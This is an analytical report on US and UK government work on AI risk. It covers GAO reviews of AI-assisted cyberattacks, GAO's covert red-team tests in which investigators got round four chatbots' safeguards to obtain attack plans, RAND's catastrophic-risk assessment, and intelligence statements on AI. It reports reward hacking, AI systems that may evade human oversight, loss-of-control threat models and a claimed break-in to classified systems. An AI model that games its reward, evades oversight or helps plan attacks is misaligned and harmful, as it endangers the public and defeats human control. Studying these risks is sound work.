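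One of their examples is fairly close to a case of uplift. In February 2026 an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread campaign and reportedly broke into several devices. The devices had weak passwords and no second identity check, and the attacker held credentials stolen in earlier incidents. The AI seems to have let the attacker work on a larger scale, although a basic precaution might well have stopped the intrusions.

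In the second example, from June 2026, a more capable group had built a malware laboratory. Its AI agents searched security research for new techniques, tried them against different security products in a test environment and reported the results. This is ordinary research and development for criminals, and AI mainly makes it faster. Speed matters partly because the attacker can keep trying until something gets through.

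Both examples come from industry reports, and companies that sell security products benefit when AI attacks look alarming. Two cases also can't show how much more damage attackers do with AI than they would without it. This is hard to measure partly because, as GAO found, there are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defence.

Defenders use the same technology to find flaws in their code and to search large amounts of network traffic. The net effect on security could therefore be positive or negative, and it probably differs between organisations. A large bank can afford the new tools and the people to run them, while a small water company may have neither. The experts who advised the auditors named cost and a shortage of AI skills among the obstacles.

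The study offers a menu of 16 policy options, none of them mandatory. They include better sharing of threat information and wider use of basic security practices, which would have helped in the February case. Two others concern control of the defenders' own AI. One would require a person to authorise consequential actions that an AI system initiates, and the other would restrict autonomous AI in consequential functions until someone has certified it. Both address passive loss of control, though the study presents them as good management of security tools. However, a defender who waits for human approval may be too slow to stop an attack that runs at machine speed.

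### Covert tests of four chatbots

GAO had earlier studied generative AI by reading companies' documents and interviewing several leading developers. In spring 2026 its investigators tested four chatbots without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released to the public on 18 November, reports that all four produced feasible plans for an attack.

The investigators chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok because usage statistics showed that these were the most widely used platforms in April 2026. After talking to experts, they settled on two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

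Every platform's safeguards reacted by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got around them each time with techniques that were already common. The resulting plans included details such as methods and specific targets, and each took less than 12 hours to produce. The investigators checked that the plans were viable through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

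This is good evidence that the safeguards on leading products could fail against a determined user. One success per platform is enough to show that, however many other attempts failed. It is somewhat reassuring that the safeguards reacted every time, since suspending an account delays an attacker and may draw attention. But those reactions also show that the systems could detect the danger and still not prevent the outcome.

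The tests are much weaker evidence about ordinary users. Government investigators with access to experts may be better at getting chatbots to help than most would-be attackers, and GAO acknowledges that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. GAO's summary labels the platforms A to D without identifying them, but readers could not rank the four companies even if they were named, because each platform was tested on only one scenario. A chatbot that helped with the grid might have refused to help with the bomb, or might have helped sooner.

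It is less clear whether the tests show uplift. The auditors said that the information wasn't new, but that plans were ready in hours rather than weeks or months. This is plausible because chatbots are good at combining scattered facts, but the summary describes no comparison group that planned the same attacks with a search engine, so the amount of time saved is uncertain. Planning is also only one stage of an attack. If an attack needs six weeks of planning and twelve weeks of preparation, cutting the planning to a day shortens the whole project by about a third.

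A shorter planning stage would leave the police less time to notice a plot. But an attacker who plans with a commercial chatbot gives the company a record of the conversation, and companies pass some of these records to law enforcement. OpenAI says it made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026, Bot Mutiny reports. An attacker who runs an open model on a private computer leaves no company with a record, and the tests did not cover this case.

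Neither scenario involved a CBRN weapon. A bomb in a crowded place could kill many people, but it wouldn't threaten a whole society. The results weaken the case for relying on chatbot safeguards alone to prevent worse attacks. They don't show that a chatbot could guide a novice through the much harder work of making a biological weapon.

Officials from the four companies generally told the auditors that they would keep improving the safety of their products.

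### The recommendations, and the office that closed

In its 2024 review of the infrastructure assessments, GAO made one recommendation, that the department quickly fix its template and share the new version with every agency involved. The department agreed and promised to finish by 31 March 2025. In February 2026 the recommendation was still open, and GAO recorded a new target of 31 March 2027.

The department said it had paused a wider policy on infrastructure security for review because of a March 2025 executive order. Officials did not expect final guidance until June 2026, and would then need more time to carry it out. The annual assessments had already lost their legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order that required them, days before the second round was due at the end of the month.

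The department published the guidelines and the framework, but both leave it to companies to act. It is harder to find any result of the CBRN report's recommendations, and the office that wrote the report no longer exists.

The DHS Weapons of Mass Destruction Office was already at risk of closure before it began the report. In October 2023, *Biden administration pleads for WMD office's salvation* (Government Executive, 2023) described a campaign to save the office, because its legal authorisation was due to expire that December and hundreds of employees could lose their jobs. The office survived, but the Trump administration's 2026 budget request proposed eliminating it. The official who had led it from 2023 to 2025 objected in *The US can't afford to dismantle DHS's Weapons of Mass Destruction Office* (The Hill), giving the example of drones spraying a chemical agent over a full stadium.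 In February 2026, a member of the House introduced the *Preserving Counterterrorism Capabilities Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) to extend the authorisation, and the House referred it to committee.

Congress instead allowed the Department of Homeland Security to dismantle its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction (CWMD) Office completely. For years, Congress's spending laws had barred the department from reorganising itself without permission, but the law for 2026 made an exception for the office, as Painter (2026) explains in *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations*, written for the Congressional Research Service. The office had closed by May. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, reports that its training programme went to the Federal Emergency Management Agency and its radiation detectors to the border agency, while a civil service coordinator replaced the assistant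 secretary who had run it.

Coyle, who writes about chemical security, thinks some of these transfers make sense, since the border agency already works where the detectors are. The loss of an assistant secretary is more worrying, because a coordinator will have less influence in the department. This particularly affects the AI work, where a recommendation to build consensus across agencies depends on someone senior enough to bring them together.

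In September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate was planning large investments in biosurveillance, which means watching for signs of an outbreak or attack, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*. The plans included new testing sites, partnerships with industry and staff to lead the work. Earlier detection would limit the harm from a biological attack whether or not the attacker had used AI, so biosurveillance is a sensible investment while nobody knows how much AI helps attackers.

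## How did RAND compare AI with nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids?

Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) compared AI with five other threats to civilization in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a RAND report for the Department of Homeland Security that came out in late October. They estimated how often large asteroids hit the Earth but refused to put a probability on an AI catastrophe. The department's report on CBRN weapons had considered only how AI might help attackers, while RAND also looked at accidents and at whether AI could take power away from people.

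### What Congress asked for

The assessment originated in the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, a U.S. Senate bill from June 2022. Congress passed a version that December as part of its annual defence legislation. The law, now in the U.S. Code, lists severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and "emerging technologies". RAND interpreted "emerging technologies" as AI and covered synthetic biology under pandemics.

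The act defines a *threat* more loosely than it defines global catastrophic and existential risk. The term includes anything that might cause systemic failure of critical infrastructure, so a cyberattack that shut down one country's power grid could qualify even if the rest of the world were unaffected.

Congress asked for figures for individual threats only where they were "reasonably feasible and credible", but it asked for a 30-year estimate of the total risk without that condition. RAND's list of its tasks includes the individual figures but omits the total. The omission is understandable because the total would have rested on several guesses, but it left the department to find that number elsewhere.

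The department already had a research centre for this kind of work, the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND runs under contract. A 2002 law allows the department to set up such centres for independent analysis, so its science directorate and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could order the study as a new task. The department had also asked RAND in 2016 for a way to identify the greatest natural and human-made risks to the country, which RAND (2018) set out in an earlier report.

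### How RAND judged the hazards

Willis and colleagues reviewed unclassified research found through keyword searches of scientific databases. For each hazard, they asked how it could cause a catastrophe, what harm would follow, how good the evidence was, whether the risk would change within ten years, and what might reduce it.

RAND sorted the harm into deaths, damage to ecosystems, damage to economies and governments, and "reduced human capability", which includes health and control over one's surroundings. The last category matters for AI because a society could survive with few deaths but no longer run its own affairs.

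RAND gave two reasons for not focusing its assessment on probability. First, there is too little evidence to calculate probabilities for several of the hazards, and RAND doubted that even a structured survey of experts would help with very new or poorly understood risks. Second, the hazards arise in such different ways that a list of probabilities would hide more than it revealed. RAND preferred to describe how each catastrophe might unfold, which shows planners where they could intervene.

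| Hazard | Worst consequences | Likelihood | Next ten years | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | worsens other catastrophes, destabilises institutions, may disempower people | "deeply uncertain" | increasing | little data or rigorous modelling |
| Asteroids and comets | global destruction, possible extinction | city-sized damage about every 100 years, global devastation about every 10 million | constant or decreasing | geological record, observations of space |
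| Nuclear war | hundreds of millions of direct deaths, billions of indirect ones | estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | increasing | good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Climate change | deaths, damage to ecosystems, slower growth | under 1% for warming above 4°C | increasing | good on near-term temperatures, weaker on tipping points |
| Pandemics | mass illness and death, social disruption | no figure | increasing | strong on natural outbreaks, weak on accidents and engineered germs |
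| Supervolcanoes | damage to ecosystems, unstable societies | about every 15,000 years | constant | good on regional effects, weaker on timing and global effects |

Willis and colleagues list AI risk as "increasing" in their table of trends, but in the accompanying text they write that uncertainties make it difficult to determine the change in AI risk "with any confidence". They should have put AI in the table's category for uncertain trends.

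RAND also treated expert opinion inconsistently. For nuclear war, it printed a table of other people's estimates. The mathematician Martin Hellman puts the chance of a large-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year, or about 54% by 2100. In a forecasting tournament, specialists put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 at 3.4%, and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, put it at 0.83%.

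Similar estimates existed for AI. Willis and colleagues cite a study in which 80 people, 32 of them with expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. If both groups meant the same thing by "catastrophe", the estimate for AI was slightly higher than the one for nuclear war. Yet the comparison table includes the range of estimates for nuclear war and omits those for AI. One defence of this choice is that nuclear weapons exist and their direct effects are well known, so people estimating the risk at least have roughly the same event in mind.

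### AI as something that worsens other dangers

Willis and colleagues argue that AI differs from the other five hazards because it has no physical effect of its own. Instead, it amplifies other dangers, "like pouring gas on a fire". Someone could use it to cause a catastrophe, or it could influence an important system in ways that conflict with human goals.

Much of the chapter explains why AI systems go wrong. Developers may give a system a goal that doesn't capture what they want. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball by rewarding it whenever a human observer thought it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. Systems also fail on inputs unlike their training data. One study of facial-analysis software found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned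 men. Attackers can also cause failures, in some cases by corrupting only 0.1% of the training data. Developers may struggle to find an error in a model whose reasoning they cannot follow, and retraining may hide the error rather than remove it.

These examples show that AI can be unreliable. An unreliable system can cause a catastrophe only if it is connected to something dangerous, and that connection is much more convincing in some of the chapter's examples than in others.

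The nuclear case is the most convincing. Willis and colleagues thought it least likely that an AI system would launch a weapon by itself. A more likely accident is that an AI system would wrongly report an incoming attack and a leader would order retaliation. A government might also strike first because it believed that its sensors and AI could find all of the enemy's weapons. The AI wouldn't have to be very capable for this to happen, as long as the leaders believed it was.

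RAND's main example for pandemics is a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system for discovering drugs, changed its goal to reward toxicity, and got designs for new chemical weapons. But chemical weapons such as nerve agents don't spread from person to person, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether AI could help someone design a contagious germ. In a second, more relevant study, a language model proposed a cover story for acquiring a pandemic agent. Willis and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker would still have to make the substance, which requires equipment as well as knowledge.

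The environmental case is the weakest. Willis and colleagues conclude that AI is "about as likely" as humans to cause a global environmental catastrophe, but if AI only matches what people would do anyway, it doesn't amplify the risk. An AI system that maximised farm output might clear forests if nobody had told it to value them, although farmers already clear forests without AI. Willis and colleagues also cite an estimate that training one model produced about 600,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, which is roughly what 55 average people emit in a year by their figure of 11,000 pounds per person.

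Willis and colleagues also worried about AI in finance, politics and infrastructure. In 2012 faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in a day, before anyone could correct it. One of the assessment's thresholds for global catastrophe, $10 trillion in damage, is about 23,000 times larger. Attackers could also corrupt the AI that guards a power grid, or use AI to manipulate voters more cheaply. They thought that whether such disruptions became catastrophic would depend more on how fragile and interconnected existing systems were than on any revolutionary ability of AI.

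Overall, RAND found "inadequate evidence" that these effects would lead to a global catastrophe within 30 years. It did not estimate how many people an AI catastrophe might kill, even to the nearest factor of ten.

### Human disempowerment

All but one of the dangers in the chapter are existing risks made worse. The exception is active loss of control, caused by an AI system that has become far more capable than people, either by design or by improving itself.

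Willis and colleagues called the likelihood of this over 100 years "unknowable". They saw "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within 30 years. They asked what a highly capable system would have to do to cause a catastrophe, and described the existing answers as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles".

Willis and colleagues reasonably ask for a mechanism, but they give little support for their 30-year judgment. The footnote cites an article about AI consciousness and a paper on whether language models really gain new abilities suddenly. A system could escape human control without being conscious, and it could become dangerous through steady improvement as well as sudden jumps. Elsewhere in the chapter, they cite more relevant evidence, including early research suggesting that trying to train an AI system to be honest might make it better at being dishonest. That is far from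 a takeover, but it bears directly on whether people could correct a system with the wrong goals.

RAND has since taken the subject more seriously. *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, from RAND, features a September 2026 paper on American strategy for superintelligence and notes that a growing number of experts think superintelligence is possible. This isn't a retraction, because RAND's researchers are free to disagree with one another.

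### What does it mean to rank these risks together?

Willis and colleagues plotted the hazards by how far the consequences would spread and how good the evidence was, but didn't rank them by size. They plotted "unaligned" AGI separately from AI's effects on existing risks. Governments can plan now for small asteroids, which are well understood and would do regional damage. For poorly understood global threats, they recommended research, international cooperation and strategies that would work in many different scenarios.

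Readers can still compare the likelihood of an asteroid strike and an AI catastrophe. An asteroid that devastates the whole world hits about once every 10 million years, so the chance of one in the next 30 years is about 3 in a million. If the chance of an equally bad AI catastrophe in that time is even 1 in 10,000, it is more than 30 times as likely as the asteroid. Someone would have to be confident that the chance is under 3 in a million to rank AI below the asteroid, and nobody has evidence that good about a new technology.

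The same approach fails for nuclear war. Hellman's full range is 0.3–3% a year, or roughly 9–60% over 30 years. Estimates for AI vary even more, so either risk could rank higher.

Because AI can amplify other risks, the total Congress wanted would also have to avoid double counting. If the 30-year chance of nuclear war were 20% without AI and 24% with it, the nuclear estimate of 24% would already include the extra four points, and listing them again under AI would count the same wars twice. AI might also reduce some risks, for instance by speeding up vaccine development, so Willis and colleagues wanted governments to consider the "net risk". In practice, it often matters little whether a risk is listed under AI or nuclear war, since keeping AI out of launch decisions reduces both dangers.

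Sorting hazards by the quality of the evidence has a drawback, because the evidence reflects how much research people have done as well as how dangerous a hazard is. RAND recommends writing plans when a risk assessment has "adequate evidence" behind it, which could delay plans for AI by years. But it also recommends that governments adapt their planning to uncertainties that research cannot resolve.

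The options for AI itself include safer design, human oversight, the ability to undo changes to a system and a pause in development, though the final recommendations don't call for a pause. Willis and colleagues marked recovery as "not applicable" because nobody knows what form an AI catastrophe would take. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter. If the main danger is a worse pandemic or a nuclear war, the recovery plans for those disasters apply. Planners can also prepare for loss of control itself, which RAND Europe studied for the British government the following year.

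### Two readings of the same report

In *Global Existential Risks*, the political scientist Roger Pielke drew his main lesson from what the assessment said about climate change. RAND discussed defining a catastrophic health risk as one that kills a quarter of the population, and found no published study suggesting that climate change could cause a single event on that scale. Pielke concluded that climate change is a serious problem but not an existential risk, and warned against letting it overshadow risks that are. He also praised RAND's distance from political appointees.

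The assessment also supports a more worried reading. In a footnote, Willis and colleagues write that "low confidence is not a proxy for low probability". They call only asteroid or comet impacts and supervolcanic eruptions very unlikely. For the other four hazards, including climate change and AI, they write that deep uncertainty prevents a reliable assessment of the potential for global catastrophe or extinction.

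Pielke's reading is stronger for climate change than a similar one would be for AI. Scientists have studied the climate intensively for decades and would probably have found any plausible route to billions of deaths in a single event. By 2024, far fewer people had studied how AI might cause a catastrophe, so the lack of evidence was much less reassuring.

### Did the government do the rest of what the act required?

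The Secretary of Homeland Security had to report to Congress by 23 December 2023. RAND's assessment came out ten months later, and it is unclear whether the department sent Congress anything else.

The act also requires the department, with FEMA, to write a strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophe and add it to the federal government's emergency plans. According to the U.S. Code, the planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the military can offer little help. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year after it is added to the plans. The department must report to Congress within a year of the exercise and recommend any further preparations and legal powers the government needs.

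Congress set no deadline for the strategy. It is unclear whether the department has written it, and the deadlines for the exercise and the follow-up report don't start until it has. A national exercise began in April 2026, according to Legis1, a site that follows Congress, but there is no sign that it was the one the act requires. The site also reports that congressional researchers found the government has no formal system for tracking the lessons of such exercises.

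The next assessment isn't due until December 2033, although Pielke recommended an update every year or two. A ten-year gap matters little for supervolcanoes, but AI changes faster, and the AI chapter was written when GPT-4 was a leading model.

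## What do intelligence agencies say in public about advanced AI?

American intelligence agencies publish an annual assessment of threats to the country. Between 2023 and 2026 AI grew from a few lines to one of its main themes, but the agencies wrote about AI mostly as something China and other rivals would use. In October 2025 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, went further and warned that AI systems might escape human control. By June 2026 the most urgent public warnings were about hacking, and a US senator was repeating what the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) had told him about an American AI model and the government's secret networks.

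### Four annual assessments

A law passed in December 2020 requires the Annual Threat Assessment. The National Intelligence Council, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), prepares it with the other intelligence agencies, and the agencies' heads then answer questions about it in Congress. The table compares the main AI passages in four editions.

| Edition | What AI might do | Who would do it | Time frame | Stated likelihood | AGI or loss of control |
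| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | spread faster than governments can prevent "dangerous outcomes"; combine with other technologies into surprising new threats | adversaries in general | none for AI itself | surprising breakthroughs "likely" | not in the technology section |
| 2024 | deepfakes, misinformation, computer viruses, new chemical weapons, repression of dissidents abroad | China, Russia, repressive governments | "next several years" for repression | repression "likely"; none for viruses or chemical weapons | not in the technology section |
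| 2025 | fake news, impersonation, support for cyberattacks, loss of the American lead | China | 2030 for the lead | China "almost certainly" has a strategy to take the lead, and its army "probably" plans the rest | not in the passage on Chinese technology |
| 2026 | loss of the American lead; faster targeting, better weapons, more autonomous vehicles | China for the lead; otherwise nobody in particular | 2030 for the lead, "coming years" for the rest | none | no AGI; humans must keep control of "the machines" |

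The U.S. Intelligence Community (2023) wrote that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than companies and governments could "prevent dangerous outcomes". It used information from before 18 January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release. A year later, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) repeated much of the sentence but left out the phrase about dangerous outcomes, and instead included concerns about civil liberties, privacy and ethics.

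The 2024 edition's general warning was milder, but it included more concrete warnings. It said that Russia was using AI to make deepfakes and was developing the ability to fool experts, and that people in war zones might be among the most valuable targets. It also listed AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons as possible "unintended consequences" of progress in AI. Presumably the analysts meant that the AI's developers would not have intended them, since people who make chemical weapons usually do so deliberately.

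The Office of the Director of National Intelligence organized its 2025 *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* by who was behind each threat, with one part on criminals and terrorists and another on hostile states, so most of its discussion of AI appears under China. The office reported that pro-China accounts had used AI-generated news anchors in 2024 to stir up arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion. It also judged that the Chinese army probably planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate people.

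In 2025 the analysts judged that China "almost certainly" (95–99%) had an AI strategy. This was the safest claim in the table, because China had announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. The analysts gave no probability that the strategy would succeed, which would have been more useful but much harder to estimate.

### The 2026 edition

In March 2026 the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and covered it and quantum computing in a new chapter on technological challenges. The AI passage takes up about one of the report's 34 pages.

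Most of that page is about competition, and it leaves the impression that the main danger is falling behind. The agencies wrote that leadership in AI gives the United States a first-mover advantage, and that progress elsewhere threatens it. They called China the most capable competitor, with a large pool of talent, extensive data, government money and a growing set of foreign partners. They also wanted advanced chips made in the United States, because only a few regions can make them.

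The agencies wrote that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and of how people use AI. The statement applies to AI in general, though the examples that follow are mostly military. Armed forces have already used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions, and AI could make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. The agencies added that such uses need careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deploys them widely.

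It isn't clear which danger the passage warns about, because its wording would cover two. One is a serious error, such as a drone mistaking an ambulance for a tank, after which operators can still ground the rest of the fleet. The other is a system that resists being grounded, which engineers would need different measures to prevent. The passage also reads more like advice than a forecast, because it names no actor, date or likelihood, so no later event could prove it wrong.

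The director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, was a little more explicit at the Senate hearing on 18 March. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) said that people must stay in control of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". Here the threat comes from the machines themselves rather than from a foreign military or terrorists using them. Gabbard told the senators that her statement conveyed the agencies' assessment, not her own opinions, but the remark was a single sentence in a long speech, and she gave no evidence or probability for it.

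The written assessment's section on cyber threats doesn't mention AI, but Gabbard also said in her statement that AI would likely accelerate those threats. Her only example of an AI-enabled attack was an extortion campaign in August 2025 against governments, health care, emergency services and religious institutions. The details match a case that Anthropic published that month, in which a criminal used the company's coding tool against at least 17 organisations, so the example may have come from Anthropic's own report.

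Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition no longer mentions AI-made disinformation. The edition also omits the 2024 warning about AI-generated viruses and chemical weapons. Its chapter on weapons of mass destruction still says that advances in biotechnology could lead to new biological threats, but it doesn't connect them to AI.

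Nothing public suggests that Russia and China had given up on deepfakes. The assessment more likely omitted the subject because the government had changed what it wanted its analysts to cover. Gabbard told the Senate that the assessment followed the order of the president's National Security Strategy, and in August 2025 she had announced plans to shrink ODNI, including the centre that tracked foreign influence campaigns.

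Outside readers mostly liked what was left. The National Interest (2026) gave the pages on cyber and hostile states a strong grade but criticized the agencies for hedging on particular cyber operations already under way. Small Wars Journal (2026) compared three editions and saw a shift from a list of separate dangers in 2024 to a single connected system in 2026. AI fits easily into such a system because it can make many of the other dangers worse.

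### Why is there so little about loss of control?

One explanation is the time frame. The assessment concentrates on threats "primarily during the next year", and a risk can be serious over decades but too small to notice in any single year. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophic loss of control is 5% over 20 years, spread evenly. The chance in each year is then

1 − 0.95^(1/20) ≈ 0.26%.

The lowest phrase on the American scale, "almost no chance", starts at 1%. Analysts could reasonably leave a smaller risk out of every edition, even if it added up to a 1-in-20 chance of catastrophe over 20 editions. If the risk grows as AI improves, it would look even smaller in the early years.

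But the agencies don't apply the one-year limit strictly. In the 2026 edition, they predict that the number of missiles able to reach the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They also devote a section to quantum computers, which could break the encryption that protects bank and medical records. No country has built a quantum computer that can do this, and the agencies say the timing is unclear. They could have written a similar paragraph about AI systems that evade human control, because no system can do so reliably yet, nobody knows when that might change, and the consequences could be severe.

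The agencies' mandate is another possible explanation, because they exist to watch foreign threats and an accident at a Californian company isn't one. But the assessment can include threats that don't involve a hostile government if the people in charge want them there. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's 2024 edition had sections on extreme weather and infectious disease, and cited a projection that weather linked to El Niño would cost the world more than $3 trillion in lost output over the rest of the decade. The 2026 edition has no section on either subject.

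Executive Order 12333, which has governed American intelligence agencies since 1981, treats a company incorporated in the United States as a "US person" and restricts what they may collect about it. The agencies can read what the company publishes and accept what it volunteers, but they can't spy on it as they might on a laboratory in Beijing.

This matters for AI because the most capable models are American. The agencies can investigate Chinese developers, whose best models are some months behind, more freely than the American companies where a loss of control would probably happen first. An analyst who wanted to know whether a new model had tried to deceive its testers would have to ask the developer.

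### Magnifier or new kind of threat?

Some people think the agencies are largely right to treat AI as something that mainly magnifies existing threats. They think intelligence officers should look for its use by the criminals, propagandists and armies they already watch. The cases the agencies cite support this view. A person ran the extortion campaign of August 2025, and people chose what the fake news anchors would say. RAND reached a similar conclusion in 2024 when it compared AI to gas poured on a fire. Adding every imaginable danger to an agency's list would also make the list less useful to the officials who have to act on it.

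The less charitable view is that analysts trained to ask who intends to harm the country will overlook a danger that nobody intends. The best evidence for this is the 2025 edition, which has chapters on criminals, terrorists and hostile states but none that would cover an AI system that had escaped from its developer.

That is a fair criticism of the 2025 edition but not of the assessment in general, because the editions before and after it covered technologies, and two of them also covered the weather. The magnifier view describes the attacks of the past few years well, but nobody would expect those attacks to show whether a much more capable system would stay under control. The 2026 text is consistent with both the view that loss of control is impossible and the view that it has a 10% chance of happening over 20 years.

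### Global Trends and its authors

The US National Intelligence Council used to produce a public report that was better suited to this kind of question. *Global Trends* came out roughly every four years from 1997 and looked about two decades ahead.

The 2021 edition, *Global Trends 2040*, did mention loss of control. A short passage on existential risks listed "runaway AI" alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. It described these as improbable events with very large effects that are hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, and recommended identifying them early. The report came out more than a year before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field took the subject seriously. But the passage only named the risk, without explaining how AI might run away, so it shows little more than awareness of the idea.

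The council's Strategic Futures Group wrote these reports. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that ODNI would close the group, saying that its draft of the next edition had broken professional standards and promoted a political agenda. Outsiders can't judge that accusation without seeing the draft. The closure left the yearly assessment, which looks only a short way ahead, as the main public account of how American intelligence agencies see the future. Other offices may study loss of control in secret, but Congress and the public can't check or dispute that work.

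### MI5 and the "next frontier"

Two months after Gabbard's announcement, the head of MI5 spoke about AI. In *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, a speech at the service's headquarters on 16 October 2025, McCallum (2025) described near-record numbers of terrorism investigations and fast-growing threats from foreign states. According to Insurance Journal (2025), he said that terrorists were already using AI for propaganda and to scout targets, that states were using it to manipulate elections and sharpen cyberattacks, and that MI5 was using it to work more effectively.

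Ken McCallum then went beyond the familiar view of AI as a magnifier. He said his service also had to consider "potential future risks" from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He promised to choose his words carefully because of the risk of hype, and The Independent quotes him as saying he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios". But he thought it would be "reckless" to ignore the potential for harm, and said work on it had begun.

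Two years earlier, the one British paper on AI that drew on intelligence had barely touched on loss of control, so McCallum's speech was a real change in what British intelligence was willing to say in public. But the speech was not an assessment. He gave no likelihood, date or evidence, and he committed himself to very little by using "potential", "future" and "may" in a single clause. The House of Lords Library quotes the speech in a briefing for peers and adds that nobody is certain how likely or how damaging a loss of control would be.

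McCallum's speech doesn't show that MI5 knew something the Americans didn't. He was speaking for one service, while the American assessment needs the agreement of many agencies, which tends to remove the boldest statements. MI5 also works domestically, so a danger that starts inside a British company or laboratory fits its role more easily than that of an agency focused on foreign threats. The law governing MI5 tells it to protect national security and names spies, terrorists and saboteurs as particular examples, which leaves room for new kinds of threat.

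The two countries' positions are also closer than they first appear. Five months after McCallum's remarks, Gabbard spoke of machines that act autonomously against American interests, which is roughly the same danger he described. The clearest difference is that McCallum said his service was working on it.

### How good were Britain's cyber forecasts?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has published forecasts with dates and probability words, so they are easier to check against events than speeches are. In January 2024 it judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It expected AI to help attackers mostly with familiar tasks, such as writing convincing messages and researching victims. It thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 and would at first be limited to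 attackers with good data, expertise and money.

The first forecast seems to have come true, though it is hard to say how much AI contributed. The centre dealt with 204 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. Some of the increase may have come from better reporting or more ambitious criminals.

The second prediction is easier to check. The first well-documented case of an AI system doing most of the work in a sophisticated operation was a Chinese spying campaign using Claude that Anthropic detected in September 2025. The centre was about right on the timing and right that a state would be behind it, but the spies used a commercial model and did not need to build or train their own.

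In May 2025 the centre forecast that, by 2027, AI would shorten the time between the announcement of a software flaw and the first attacks that exploit it. It thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely (25–35%) over the same period. The multi-stage attacks by AI agents that the US Government Accountability Office described in November 2026 were not fully automated, so they did not contradict the forecast, but someone making a new forecast at the end of 2026 would surely have chosen a higher probability.

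The law firm Mishcon de Reya made a similar prediction in 2026. It expected the most advanced AI-enabled operations to stay with capable states that can adapt models or build their own, while most other groups use commercial and open-source tools for what they already do. That prediction depends on commercial tools being worse than what a state can build. If a company owns the best hacking model in the world, the advantage goes to whoever can get access to it, which could be a state, a criminal with a stolen account or a customer who has bypassed the safeguards.

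### "Not years, it is months"

On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) issued a joint warning to leaders of organisations. The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence closely. The agencies wrote that they expected frontier models to exceed industry's expectations and transform attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

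When New Zealand's cyber chief, Catriona Robinson, joined the Five Eyes call to action, she explained that frontier AI can find and exploit weaknesses at unprecedented speed and scale, lowers the barriers for attackers, and leaves defenders less time (New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*, 2026).

A small change in attackers' speed can leave a company exposed for much longer. Suppose a company installs every security update 14 days after its release, and attackers need ten days to study the update, identify the flaw it fixes and write an attack. The company is exposed for four days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the company is exposed for 13 days, more than three times as long. To get back to four days, it would have to install updates within five days of their release, which is difficult for a hospital that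 has to test every change before applying it to medical equipment.

The statement is vaguer as a forecast than the British centre's own work. It uses no probability words and doesn't specify which industry expectations the models will exceed, or by how much. "Months" could mean three or eighteen. These would be serious faults in an intelligence assessment, but the agencies were trying to persuade executives to spend money on security, and a table of probabilities would probably have been less persuasive. The advice is also sound over a wide range of outcomes, because faster updates also help against attackers who don't use AI.

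The urgency is still striking, given that the cyber section of the American assessment had not mentioned AI three months earlier. The agencies may have learned a lot that spring. Or cyber specialists may have believed this for some time, and issuing their own statement may have let them say it without negotiating the wording with every other agency. The statement is about people who use AI to attack computers, and does not support McCallum's worry about systems that act on their own.

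It names no model either. But the agencies published it eleven days after a startling claim about one.

### What the NSA is supposed to have told Senator Warner

At a hearing on 11 June, Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said General Joshua Rudd had told him that Mythos, a model made by Anthropic, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks. Rudd leads both the NSA and the Pentagon's Cyber Command.

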